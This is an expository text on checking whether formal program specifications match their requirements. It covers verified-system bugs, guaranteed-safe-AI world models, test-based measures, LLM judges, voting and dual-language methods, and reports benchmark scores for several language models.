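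IronFleet's developers disputed that this was a bug. They said they had known about the omission, that their definition of correct behaviour did not include the guarantee, and that applications could filter out repeated requests themselves. They added a comment to the code to clarify this. The specification may well be faithful for a user who filters repeats, but it is too weak for one who expects the library to do so.

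The other specification bug was a vacuous check in one of Chapar's sample clients. After finding that a post contained the word "Uploaded", the client should have checked that the matching photo was there. Instead, it checked that the post was not empty, which could never fail.

One of the tool bugs made every proof vacuous. IronFleet's build tool read the verifier's error count but not the later line reporting that the prover had crashed, so after a crash it accepted any program, even one that asserted "false". This happened in practice because the prover came with incompatible libraries and crashed whenever it started. Fonseca and colleagues recommend regularly giving a verifier programs that it should reject, which applies the "false" test to the tool itself.

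These were research prototypes, and three systems are too few to support general rates. But in more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the three systems' implementations of their protocols, the difficult rules by which servers agree. A year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems included 12 such mistakes. The proofs seem to have prevented mistakes in the parts they covered. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in the layer that connects it to the outside world.

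### A world model for AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying the same kind of argument to advanced AI. An AI system would come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier has to provide a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that holds relative to the model. In Jackson and Zave's scheme, the world model is the domain knowledge and the safety specification is the requirement.

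The main objection is that nobody can write an adequate world model for the dangers that matter most. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also from 2024, that proofs give strong guarantees only about symbols. The effects of a new molecule on a human body, for example, are too complex to model in enough detail, and nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

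Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model need not be exact. It can allow for a range of outcomes wherever knowledge is uncertain, and a proof then covers all of them. A model of a landing that allowed any combination of wheels to touch first would have included what happened in Warsaw. But someone has to choose a wide enough range, and widening it makes the specification harder for the AI system to meet. If the range is too wide, no system can meet it.

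In the later paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues try to avoid relying on one model. They consider many theories of the world and weigh them by how well they fit the evidence. Before an action goes ahead, the system looks for a plausible theory that gives a pessimistic estimate of the action's risk, and uses it to set an upper bound on the probability of harm under the unknown true theory. Their results still assume that the true theory is among the candidates.

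## Testing a specification with examples and deliberate errors

Few users can write down everything they want from a program, but they can usually say which output is right for a particular input. A tester can therefore check a specification against examples, much as programmers test code. The tester collects correct input-output pairs and checks that the specification accepts them, then corrupts the outputs and checks that the specification rejects the corrupted pairs. The second check is essential because a postcondition that allows every output would pass the first.

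A specification that rejects a correct input-output pair excludes programs the user would accept, so it is too strong or wrong. A specification that accepts a corrupted pair is too weak or wrong, unless no program can satisfy it.

### Two measures and a small example

Lahiri's 2024 paper turns this idea into two measures. Let T be a set of pairs (x, y) in which y is a correct output for x, and let Q be the postcondition. Q passes the first measure, which Lahiri calls correctness, if

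Q(x, y) is true for every (x, y) in T.

For the second measure, completeness, a script changes each output y into several others and collects the altered pairs in a set T′. The score is the share of them that Q rejects:

completeness = (number of pairs in T′ for which Q is false) / (number of pairs in T′).

Neither measure needs a program that solves the task, so an author can test a specification before anyone writes the code.

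One task in Lahiri's data asks for the largest difference between any two elements of a list. Its specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every difference. For the list [2, 1, 5, 3], the right output is 4. Lahiri's script alters an integer by adding or subtracting a random number between 1 and 10, so from 4 it might produce 1, 3, 5, 9 and 12.

| Output | "At least every difference" | "At least every difference, and equal to one of them" |
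|---|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | accepts | accepts |
| 1 | rejects | rejects |
| 3 | rejects | rejects |
| 5 | accepts | rejects |
| 9 | accepts | rejects |
| 12 | accepts | rejects |
| Completeness | 2/5 = 0.4 | 5/5 = 1 |

The score depends partly on luck. The weaker contract rejects every altered output below 4 and accepts every one above it, so its score would average 0.5 over many runs. But there is about a 1.6% chance that the script draws five different numbers below 4, in which case the contract would get a perfect score on this list.

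Lahiri compared the scores of 64 Dafny specifications with labels from human reviewers. With a few exceptions, specifications labelled "strong" scored above 0.66 and those labelled "weak" scored below. The exceptions included the largest-difference contract, which reviewers had called strong, and the common-elements contract, which scored 0.6.

The tests contained mistakes too. In a task that cubes a number, someone had copied the expected output for 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a correct specification failed. A failed test shows that the specification and the example disagree, and a person still has to find out which is wrong.

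### Checking formulas that do not run

A computer can check the largest-difference contract by using two nested loops to go through all pairs of positions in a list. But verification languages also allow formulas that a computer cannot run directly, such as a statement about all integers.

Lahiri therefore uses the verifier to carry out the test. He gives Dafny a method that has the contract under test, assumes the input is [2, 1, 5, 3], and returns the output from the test, such as 4. If the method verifies, the contract accepts that input and output. Verification should fail when the output has been corrupted. A failed proof doesn't normally show that a statement is false, but Lahiri conjectures that it is strong evidence here, since Dafny has just proved nearly the same statement with the correct output.

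This method fails on some correct specifications. A specification that counts the true values in a list may use a recursive function, and Dafny unfolds such functions only to a limited depth. To confirm that 91 is not prime, the verifier has to find a divisor, such as 7. Because of cases like these, and files that the script could not read properly, Lahiri could test only 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection.

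Agarwal and colleagues combine proof with execution. Their evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts a given pair, and separately that it rejects the pair. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator compiles the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it. In the leftmost-search contract, for example, "no earlier position holds k" becomes a loop over the earlier positions that stops if it finds k. Compilation works only when every "for all" and "there exists" has a finite range.

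Some tests end without a verdict, usually because a tool runs out of time. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025), an evaluation of 14 language models, produced many such results. Manual inspection suggested that the specifications behind them tended to be better than those that failed, so counting these results as failures would penalize good specifications.

### Verus-SpecGym

Agarwal and colleagues tested specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. For each problem, a language model had 75 minutes and a budget of $2.50 to write a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. It could try its draft on three sample tests, which a faithful specification should accept. The other tests were hidden, and the model succeeded only if its specification passed all of them.

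Good corrupted examples are hard to invent, so Agarwal and colleagues took many of theirs from Codeforces "hacks". In a hack, one contestant submits an input meant to make another contestant's program fail, after that program has passed the official tests. If the website rejects the input as invalid, the precondition should reject it too. If the input is valid but the program gives a wrong answer, the postcondition should reject that pair of input and answer. If the program answers correctly, the pair becomes another correct example.

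| Test | What the specification should do | Average number per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | accept | 80 |
| Invalid input | reject | 21 |
| Valid input with a right output | accept | 78 |
| Valid input with a wrong output | reject | 55 |

Agarwal and colleagues kept inputs that break a stated rule, such as a stick of length −1. They discarded malformed inputs, such as the word "hello" where a number belongs, because these never reach the precondition.

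A language model wrote the code that turns each text file from Codeforces into Verus values. Agarwal and colleagues accepted this code only if a second piece of code, also written by the model, could turn the values back into exactly the original text, which shows that no information was lost. As with lean-zip, this round trip can miss errors. If both pieces of code swapped the same two fields, the text would come back unchanged, but the specification would be tested on the wrong input.

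| Model | Passes every test | Passes every test it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

These scores date from May 2026, and newer models probably do better. The difference between the columns shows how much the tests with invalid inputs and wrong outputs lower the scores. Without those tests, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 19 points higher and come close to Gemini.

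A low score doesn't always mean a model misunderstood the problem. The three open-source models at the bottom of the table often wrote specifications that did not compile. GPT-5.3 Codex failed on 245 problems. In 54 of these, its specification did not compile, and in the other 191, it compiled but gave a wrong verdict on at least one test. When the same model judged these 191 specifications, it labeled 49 of them (26%) correct.

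GPT-5.3 Codex could often solve the problems it failed to specify. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on 187 of these problems, where each input has a single right output, and it wrote a working Python program for 153. Its success at writing specifications also varied between attempts. In three attempts at all 581 problems, it succeeded at least once on 75.6% but all three times on only 34.8%.

### Three kinds of failure

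Some specifications accepted wrong outputs. One problem asks the program to split a range of whole numbers into pairs so that the two numbers in each pair have no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3 Codex's postcondition required only that the numbers in a pair not both be even. There are three ways to pair up 3, 4, 5 and 6:

| Pairs | Common factor | Right answer? | GPT-5.3 Codex's postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
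| (3, 4) and (5, 6) | none | yes | accepts |
| (3, 5) and (4, 6) | 4 and 6 share 2 | no | rejects |
| (3, 6) and (4, 5) | 3 and 6 share 3 | no | accepts |

Two hacks contained the pairing in the last row, which exposed the mistake. A tester who happened to choose the middle row as the corrupted output would have missed it.

In another problem, the task is to choose four sticks from a list to form a rectangle with the smallest possible P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S is the area. For sticks of lengths 2, 8, 1, 4, 8, 2, 1 and 5, the answer is a 1 × 2 rectangle, for which P²/S is 18. GPT-5.3 Codex's postcondition requires the sticks to form a rectangle but does not require P²/S to be minimal, so it also accepts a 1 × 8 rectangle, for which P²/S is 40.5. Kimi K2.6's postcondition does not even require the sticks to come from the list.

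Other specifications omitted a guarantee about the input. In one problem, the program receives n rectangles, at least n − 1 of which are guaranteed to share a point, and has to find such a point. GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote preconditions that check each rectangle's coordinates but leave out this guarantee. Their preconditions therefore allow three rectangles that don't touch, even though no point lies in two of them. With a faithful postcondition, such a contract is infeasible.

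The remaining specifications rejected correct outputs. For one problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a complicated postcondition based on unions of intervals that excluded correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the same problem with a simpler column-by-column description.

### Comparing with a reference specification

Tests cover only some inputs. If a trusted specification already exists, a prover can try to show that a new specification agrees with it on every input. In VERINA, Ye and colleagues do this for 189 programming tasks in Lean, each with a reference specification that at least two of the researchers reviewed.

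Let P₀ and Q₀ be the reference precondition and postcondition, and let P₁ and Q₁ be the ones a language model wrote. The evaluator looks for proofs of four statements:

- Every input that satisfies P₀ satisfies P₁.
- Every input that satisfies P₁ satisfies P₀.
- For every valid input, every output that satisfies Q₁ satisfies Q₀.
- For every valid input, every output that satisfies Q₀ satisfies Q₁.

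If all four hold, the two specifications allow exactly the same programs. When the prover can't settle a statement, the evaluator runs tests instead. A counterexample refutes the statement, but if all the tests pass, the evaluator reports only that the statement "might hold".

Ye and colleagues made at least three corrupted tests from almost every correct test. One of their tasks, removing an element from an array, shows why the corrupted tests should vary. The reference postcondition has three clauses: the result is one element shorter, the elements before the removed one stay the same, and the later ones move one place to the left. Removing the element at position 2 (counting from 0) from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5].

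| Corrupted output | Length | Elements before | Elements after |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 4] | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| [2, 2, 4, 5] | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| [1, 2, 4, 4] | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

Each corrupted output violates exactly one of the three clauses. If a language model's postcondition lacks one of those clauses, it will accept the output that violates that clause and still reject the other two.

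The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, wrote a fully matching specification for 52.3% of the tasks. At the time, general-purpose models could prove at most 4.9% of VERINA's reference programs correct in one attempt, so many of the comparisons probably relied on tests rather than proofs. Provers have improved much since then, so proofs should settle more of them.

This approach needs an expert to write a correct reference for every task. Agarwal and colleagues chose tests over references because of that work. References can also be wrong, as two of the ML-KEM formulas were.

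### Buggy programs as tests

A tester can also put the deliberate error in the program. The altered program is called a mutant, and a specification "kills" it by rejecting at least one of its wrong outputs.

Endres and colleagues used this approach in 2023. They also tested postconditions written by language models on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. According to Lahiri's 2026 article, the postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs, including some that Daikon, an older tool that infers likely properties of a program, had missed. The result was an early sign that such specifications could be useful outside small exercises, but it does not show what current models can do, because the models of 2023 were much weaker.

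Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, tested preconditions as well as postconditions. They asked language models to write contracts for 164 Python problems from HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval. The models were given only each function's header and description. A tool called CrossHair then searched for false alarms, which are inputs that the contract allows even though the task rules them out or the contract rejects a correct program on them. A contract passed if CrossHair found none within 60 seconds, and 81.1% of GPT-5's contracts passed.

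Of those contracts, 39.5% killed every mutant. The mutants were faulty solutions written by an early version of ChatGPT, with a median of 55 per problem. Richter and Wehrheim define this percentage as a share of the contracts that raised no false alarm, although one passage in their paper describes it as a share of all the contracts. Under their definition, about 32% of all GPT-5's contracts (0.811 × 0.395) passed both checks.

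A contract that kills 54 of 55 mutants still fails this standard. However, the test suite makes the standard easier to meet by supplying inputs that trigger each bug. When CrossHair searched for those inputs instead, the figure fell to 29.9%.

When Richter and Wehrheim asked GPT-5 for a postcondition alone, only 13.0% of the results raised no false alarm. The false alarms arose mostly because nothing ruled out invalid inputs. For example, one problem asks for the largest prime factor of a number n that is above 1 and not prime. A postcondition from the earlier study by Endres and colleagues requires the result to divide n and to have no divisor from 2 up to its own square root. CrossHair reported a false alarm for n = 1, which the task excludes. The postcondition also does not require the factor to be the largest. For n = 12, it accepts the right answer, 3, but also 2 and even 1, which has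 no divisors in that range.

### Proving that a specification is weak

In these experiments, a tester had to know the right outputs. Silva and colleagues avoid this by checking whether two programs that behave differently can satisfy the same contract. Their tool, DafnyCert, takes a verified program, makes mutants of it and runs the verifier on each one with the contract unchanged. If a mutant verifies, DafnyCert looks for an input on which it and the original give different outputs. Finding one proves that the contract allows at least two outputs for that input.

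One example program computes how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is higher than a given distance. The postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. DafnyCert replaced the whole program with one that always returns 0, and the replacement passed verification. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462.

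The mutation tool that DafnyCert builds on mostly made small local changes, such as replacing one operator with another. Two of the researchers studied specifications for which the tool had found no surviving mutant and designed nine new kinds of change. One swaps the first two elements of a list, which reveals a contract that ignores order. Another replaces the whole program with a default answer, as in the ladder example.

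DafnyCert checks that a contract allows only one output for each input by having Dafny prove that two calls with the same input return the same result. Like Verus, Dafny uses only the contract when it verifies a call, so the proof can't rely on how the program works.

Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 methods from two collections and found that the contracts of 3,323 allow more than one output. In one collection, language models had been told to write a strong and a weak specification for each problem. Among the files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong allowed several outputs. Human reviewers had labelled the other collection, and only 20 of its 218 labels differed from DafnyCert's results.

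Some of these contracts may allow several outputs because the user would accept any of them. But when a task has only one right answer, DafnyCert's evidence proves that the specification allows programs the user would reject.

### Changing the specification

The tester can also put the deliberate error in the specification. The tester strengthens a contract slightly and uses the verifier to check whether the existing program still satisfies it. If it does, the program does more than the original contract requires, and the contract may be missing something.

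Suppose a binary search returns the leftmost position that holds k, but its contract accepts any position that holds k. The author strengthens the contract by adding the clause "no earlier position holds k", and the program still verifies. From this the author learns that the original contract did not specify which match to return. If the author wanted the leftmost match, the new clause should stay.

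A program often does more than its user needs. For example, a symbol table might give the nth name the address n. The verifier can find a candidate clause for the specification, but the specification's author has to decide whether the user wants it.

Removing a clause from a contract can test whether the clause is redundant. Rerunning the verifier on the program does not help, because any program that satisfies the original contract also satisfies the reduced one. The tester can instead check whether the remaining clauses imply the removed one. In the sorting contract, the clause that each number must occur as often in the output as in the input already implies that the lengths are equal, so a separate length clause adds nothing. This is useful to know if the author thought the clause added an important requirement.

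Mistakes like these occur in serious projects too. Silva and colleagues report that IronSpec, a 2024 project on testing Dafny specifications, found ten specification bugs in six verified systems. Each bug let an incorrect program pass verification. They also note that the verified C compiler CompCert relied on a model of the PowerPC processor that set no limit on the size of a number stored inside an instruction. Both cases resemble the gap in IronFleet's specification.

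### How far a good score can mislead

A small set of tests can make a specification look better than it is. Suppose a specification gives the wrong verdict on 2 of 100 available tests. A random sample of k tests includes at least one of those two with probability 1 − C(98, k)/C(100, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This probability is about 10% for 5 tests and 75% for 50. Agarwal and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to see how their scores would change with fewer tests. The scores fell sharply over the first few tests and levelled off after roughly 25 to 50 per group. This suggests that more tests of the same kind would add little, but it gives no information about mistakes that none of the existing tests reveal.

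Tests with wrong outputs are usually scarcer than tests with right ones. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) uses about 756 correct input-output pairs for each HumanEval problem but only 10 corrupted ones. Such a test set is much better at finding specifications that reject right answers than the more dangerous ones that accept wrong answers.

A precondition can also inflate a specification's score, because a contract that allows no inputs rejects every corrupted pair. Dai and colleagues therefore count a mutant as killed only if its input satisfies the precondition.

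Artificial errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Almost any sensible postcondition rejects an answer with 7 added to it, whereas the pairing of 3 with 6 looks plausible. Lahiri's 2026 article argues that the altered outputs should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems actually make. Hacks come close to this because contestants aim them at real programs.

Dai and colleagues also used real mistakes. For LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, 1,618 of their 2,587 mutants were wrong answers that people had submitted. GPT-5.5 wrote the rest, along with all 779 mutants for HumanEval+. When a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote specifications directly, 18.3% of those for HumanEval+ accepted every correct pair and rejected every mutant, compared with 8.6% for LiveCodeBench. The real mistakes may explain part of the difference, but the LiveCodeBench problems are also harder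 and have about three times as many mutants each.

Problems with several right answers need particular care. In the task of pairing numbers, the pairs, and the numbers within each pair, may appear in any order. For the numbers 1 to 8, each valid pairing therefore has 4! × 2⁴ = 384 written forms. A specification that required the smaller number first would reject all but 24 of them. The sample answer on Codeforces would reveal this error because it includes the pair (4, 1), but a tester whose examples all put the smaller number first would miss it. A script that alters a right answer to make a wrong one may also produce another right answer, and a faithful specification then loses points for accepting it.

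Agarwal and colleagues reduce this problem by using Codeforces' own checker, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. But the checker reflects its writer's interpretation of the problem statement. One HumanEval problem asks whether the second of two words, or any rotation of it, occurs inside the first. The description doesn't mention empty words. When the first word is "abc" and the second is empty, the benchmark's expected answer is "true", but Dai and colleagues note that "false" is also plausible. A specification that required "false" would fail the test even if it was exactly what the user wanted.

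## Comparing the specification with the requirement by translation

Testing a specification requires correct outputs, and proving it equivalent to a reference requires an expert to write the reference. Often the user has only the requirement and a specification that a language model wrote from it. The simplest check is to ask another model whether the two agree. Zian Wang and colleagues (2026) use a check of this kind in *From Natural Language to Verified C* when generating C programs with contracts. They count a program as a success only if it verifies and its contract preserves the substance of the requirement.

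Such a judge rejects some faithful specifications and accepts some that are wrong. Amster and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare requirements with Dafny contracts. It disputed 20% of the faithful contracts and missed a quarter of the mismatches in which the English text was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues tried a judge that passed 26% of the specifications that had failed their tests. One likely reason is that a judge that already knows what the contract should mean tends to read that meaning into it.

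### Describing the contract without the requirement

Amster and colleagues' tool claimcheck uses two models. The first receives only the formal specification and describes in English what it guarantees. The second, the judge, compares this description with the requirement and decides whether they mean the same thing.

For example, the remove_front contract has the postcondition a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..], where a is the original array and c is the result. In Dafny, a[i..j] means the elements from position i up to but not including position j, so c is missing the last element of a instead of the first. The first model wrote that c contains "all elements except the last one". The judge compared "front" with "last" and disputed the contract.

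The right postcondition, a[1..a.Length] == c[..], looks very similar to the faulty one, so a model that had seen the requirement could easily have described the faulty contract as removing the front element. Amster and colleagues found support for this explanation when they gave the first model the requirement. The share of faulty specifications that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, while claimcheck accepted at least as many faithful ones.

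### Harmless edits and harmful ones

Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal specifications. The 362 Dafny pairs come from *Clover* (2023), an earlier system that also had a model describe a contract and compare the description with the original text. The rest are statements of mathematics competition problems in Lean (1,296), Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656), three languages for machine-checked proofs. In all 182 faulty Dafny pairs, the code still verifies.

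Researchers usually make faulty pairs by editing correct ones, so a judge could score well just by noticing which specifications look edited. To prevent this, Amster and colleagues added 1,029 rewrites that change the text of a specification but not its meaning. One joins two postcondition clauses with "and", and another replaces a statement P with "not not P". A judge that accepted only unedited specifications would accept just 825 of the 1,854 faithful pairs, or 44%.

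The score, macro recall, is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that the judge accepts and the percentage of faulty pairs that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50.

| Method, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call with both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call plus a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
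| claimcheck, with the specification also shown to the judge | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The second row is the fairer comparison because the claimcheck judge also has the list, and there the gain is 4.2 to 6.0 points. Most of this gain comes from accepting more faithful specifications. On Lean, claimcheck is worse at catching faulty ones, missing 11.6% of them compared with 4.1% for the single call with the list. Someone who mainly wants to keep faulty specifications out might prefer the single call for Lean. The Isabelle and Rocq results provide little evidence about subtle faults, because most of the faulty statements in those languages are the opposite of the right one.

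Even the best result leaves a lot of checking to do. If 200 out of 2,000 Dafny contracts were faulty, claimcheck would catch 189 and miss 11 at its measured rates. It would also flag about 149 of the 1,800 faithful contracts, so more than 40% of its warnings would be false alarms.

### Stronger judges gain less

Amster and colleagues repeated the experiment with other judges, using the version of claimcheck that also shows the judge the specification. These are the scores on Lean:

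| Judge | Single call | Single call plus list | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.7 | 55.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4 | 72.8 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 |

The weakest judge gains 27.5 points and the strongest gains 0.6. A single call to Gemini also beats the best version of claimcheck with Sonnet in every language except Dafny, so the choice of judge can matter more than the method. Hiding the specification worked better for Sonnet, but Amster and colleagues did not test this with the other judges.

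An earlier comparison favoured the direct judge. *Mathesis* (2025) tested both methods on Lean statements that language models had written and people had labelled. Translating back into English scored 0.65 and asking directly scored 0.85, on a measure where 1 is perfect. The models were older, but the mistakes were ones that models had made, not deliberate edits.

How the judge compares the two English texts also matters. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) first asked a model whether the description and the requirement were equivalent, but found the model too sensitive to differences in wording. They then had it check whether each clause in one text had a counterpart in the other, which helped them choose among several candidate translations of a requirement or reject them all.

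One example inserts an element into a Java list. The requirement is that if the index is valid, the new element will be at that index afterwards. One candidate required the index to be less than the list's size, which left out insertion at the end, and the judge gave it a score of 0.525, below the threshold of 0.6. Another candidate crashed when the inserted element was null, Java's value for "nothing", but the judge gave it a perfect score. The judge read only the English description, which said that the element at the index "equals the inserted element", so it couldn't tell how the formula handles null.

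### Translating there and back

Another method uses a solver for the comparison, a program that can prove two formulas equivalent or find a case where they differ. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a model translated 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, translated each formula back into English, and then translated that English into logic again. The solver compared the two formulas. If they differed, a model tried to find and repair the faulty step.

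This method's weakness is that the solver never uses the original requirement. The remove_front contract would probably pass, because describing it correctly means saying that the last element is missing, and translating that description correctly gives the same faulty contract. In general, if the second and third translations are accurate, the two formulas agree even if the first translation was wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a clause lost in the first step can stay lost throughout.

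The check still has some value. With the full repair system, rules that failed the check were 1.4 to 2.5 times as likely as those that passed to have an English description that contradicted the original or was unrelated to it. This may be because rules that are hard to translate cause trouble at every step. But a small language model judged the descriptions, and it flagged about 16% of the rules that passed.

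### Why a vote can choose the wrong specification

A user can ask for many specifications instead of checking one, use a solver to group those that mean the same thing, and keep one from the largest group. This method, called plurality voting, works if correct attempts agree with each other while wrong ones differ from one another.

Dai and colleagues show how it can fail on HumanEval/135, the earlier task of finding the last place where a list decreases, or −1 if it never does. Let D mean that the element at position r is smaller than the one before it, and L that no later position has this property. The model's most common specification was

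r = −1 or (D and L).

This allows −1 for every list. Of the model's 30 samples, 8 had this meaning and only 5 were correct, so the faulty version won the vote. If these shares are close to the model's underlying probabilities, even 300 samples would contain about 80 of the faulty version and 50 of the correct one, and the faulty version would almost certainly win again.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*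 (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote often failed to pick it.

Agreement is also worthless if the attempts are not independent. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had one model turn the entry criteria of clinical trials into a Dafny specification and another write a program to meet it. When both worked from the same list of extracted facts, the program verified on the first try for 50 of 52 documents. When each read the original text instead, GPT-4.1 mini's two outputs agreed on only 59.3% of the documents, although the two roles had somewhat different instructions. Nobody had labelled the right answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often the matching pairs were correct.

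### Two languages for the same task

Dai and colleagues try to make shared errors less likely by having a model write the specification in two languages, which they call contrapuntal languages. They build a new pair for each task. The model first writes 10 ordinary specifications, and an algorithm cuts these into fragments, which become the building blocks of the two languages. Each language must be able to express all 10 specifications, but the two languages must never combine the blocks in the same pattern.

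The faulty formula for HumanEval/135 illustrates the difference. In one language, it might be a chain of three blocks, "r = −1 or …", "D and …" and "L". In the other, it might be a forked tree of four blocks, "r = −1 or …", "… and …", "D" and "L". The model writes 10 specifications in each language, and the method accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

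The model can't reproduce a familiar formula by arranging the blocks the same way twice, so it has to work out separately how to express the task in each language. The blocks can also come from faulty specifications, which often contain useful parts. For HumanEval/135, both languages included a fragment that stops the specification from allowing −1 unconditionally, and the method accepted the correct specification.

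Dai and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5.4 mini and with Qwen3.6-Flash, which they ran with and without extended reasoning. The table gives averages over these three settings. A specification counts as correct if it accepted every correct input-output pair and rejected every buggy program.

| Method | Accepted specifications that are correct, HumanEval+ | Same, LiveCodeBench | Tasks with an accepted specification, HumanEval+ | Same, LiveCodeBench |
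|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating there and back | 49.3% | 28.2% | 64.6% | 52.0% |
| Plurality vote | 52.4% | 42.7% | 73.3% | 48.8% |
| Two languages | 60.3% | 56.6% | 29.8% | 8.8% |

The new method raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by an average of 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench over the best competing method in each setting. These are relative gains, not percentage points. Some accepted specifications allowed all the correct outputs. On HumanEval+, those from the new method rejected 98.6% of buggy programs, and those from the strongest competing methods rejected 92.8%. The gap was wider on LiveCodeBench, where the figures were 96.2% and 78.3%.

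The drawback is that most tasks end with no specification. That is often the right result, because the model's first samples included a correct specification for only 39.2% of HumanEval+ tasks and 13.0% of LiveCodeBench tasks. Voting produced a specification for far more tasks than that, so many of those specifications must have been wrong.

The evidence that the languages reduce shared errors is weaker. Among pairs of wrong specifications, the share with the same meaning fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on HumanEval+ and from 10.1% to 5.7% on LiveCodeBench. About four in ten accepted specifications still did not count as correct, in some cases only because the solver ran out of time. When the method accepted a wrong specification, the first samples usually included no correct one, and both languages are built from those samples.

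*FOL-Proof* (2026) makes the two attempts more independent by using a language model for only one of them. It compares the model's translation of a sentence into logic with the output of a deterministic program, which can't share the model's tendencies. If the program can't handle the sentence or the comparison is inconclusive, the method gives no verdict.

### Errors that no comparison reveals

Separate attempts can agree because they all read an ambiguous phrase the same way. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, describes a gift card that can hold at most $500 and earns a $5 bonus for any load of $100 or more. The program must refuse a load that would take the card over the limit. If someone loads $495.01 onto an empty card, the load alone is within the limit, but the bonus brings the balance to $500.01.

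Shashank's reference reading accepts this load. Two models that wrote specifications separately counted the bonus and refused the load, as did three models that wrote programs. Shashank's tool then certified all three programs, although they violate the reference reading. Many users might well prefer the models' reading, but the models' agreement can't show what this user wants.

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. In Shashank's study of four hardware designs, pairs of models disagreed on 45 requirements, and at least one model was wrong each time, as expected, because two specifications with different meanings can't both match the same intent. Models that agree can still both be wrong, as they were on 2 of the 11 requirements where they agreed.

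These methods also treat the requirement as correct. *Clover* includes a set of examples in which someone weakened the English description and the contract together. The two often still match, so a judge cannot detect the weakening by comparing them. Amster and colleagues left these examples out of their benchmark because they could not label them reliably by rule.

A requirement can contradict itself. In another of Shashank's examples, an online shop wants free shipping on orders of $50 or more, and it also wants the total charge never to fall when a customer adds items. With shipping, a $49.99 order costs $54.98, while a $50.00 order costs $50.00. A specification that includes both rules is infeasible, but a judge comparing it with the requirement would correctly say that they match. A feasibility check would find the conflict.

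### Using disagreement to find ambiguity

Disagreement between attempts can point to a phrase that needs clarifying. HumanEval/154, the earlier task about finding a word or its rotations inside another word, does not specify what to return for an empty word. When Dai and colleagues asked for specifications in the ordinary way, 13 of the 22 usable ones required "true" for an empty word and only 2 required "false", so a vote would have hidden the ambiguity. Eight of the 10 specifications written in one of the two special languages required "false", while all 10 in the other required "true".

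Shashank looks for such cases. When a phrase in the requirement seems ambiguous, an additional model writes a specification using a reading the other models did not choose. If the requirement's meaning then changes, the user gets a question about a concrete case, such as the $495.01 load. This removed all three false certificates for the gift card, but it also held back 12 of the 87 correct certificates across ten programming tasks. A later version of the rule held back only 3.

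A model can write specifications that disagree even when the requirement is clear, as it did for HumanEval/135. A solver can find an input on which two of them differ, such as [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], where one allows −1 and the other requires 1. But this input doesn't show whether the model made a mistake or the requirement allows both readings.

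## What automated provers reveal about flawed statements

If an automated theorem prover settles a supposedly hard question in a few lines, the formal statement probably doesn't mean what its author intended.

For mathematicians who use Lean, the statement of a theorem is the specification, and a proof is a solution. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts any proof of the statement as written, just as a verifier accepts any program that meets its contract. A statement that claims less than the mathematician intended is too weak, because someone can prove it without settling the intended question. A statement that claims more is too strong, and may be false even if the intended theorem is true.

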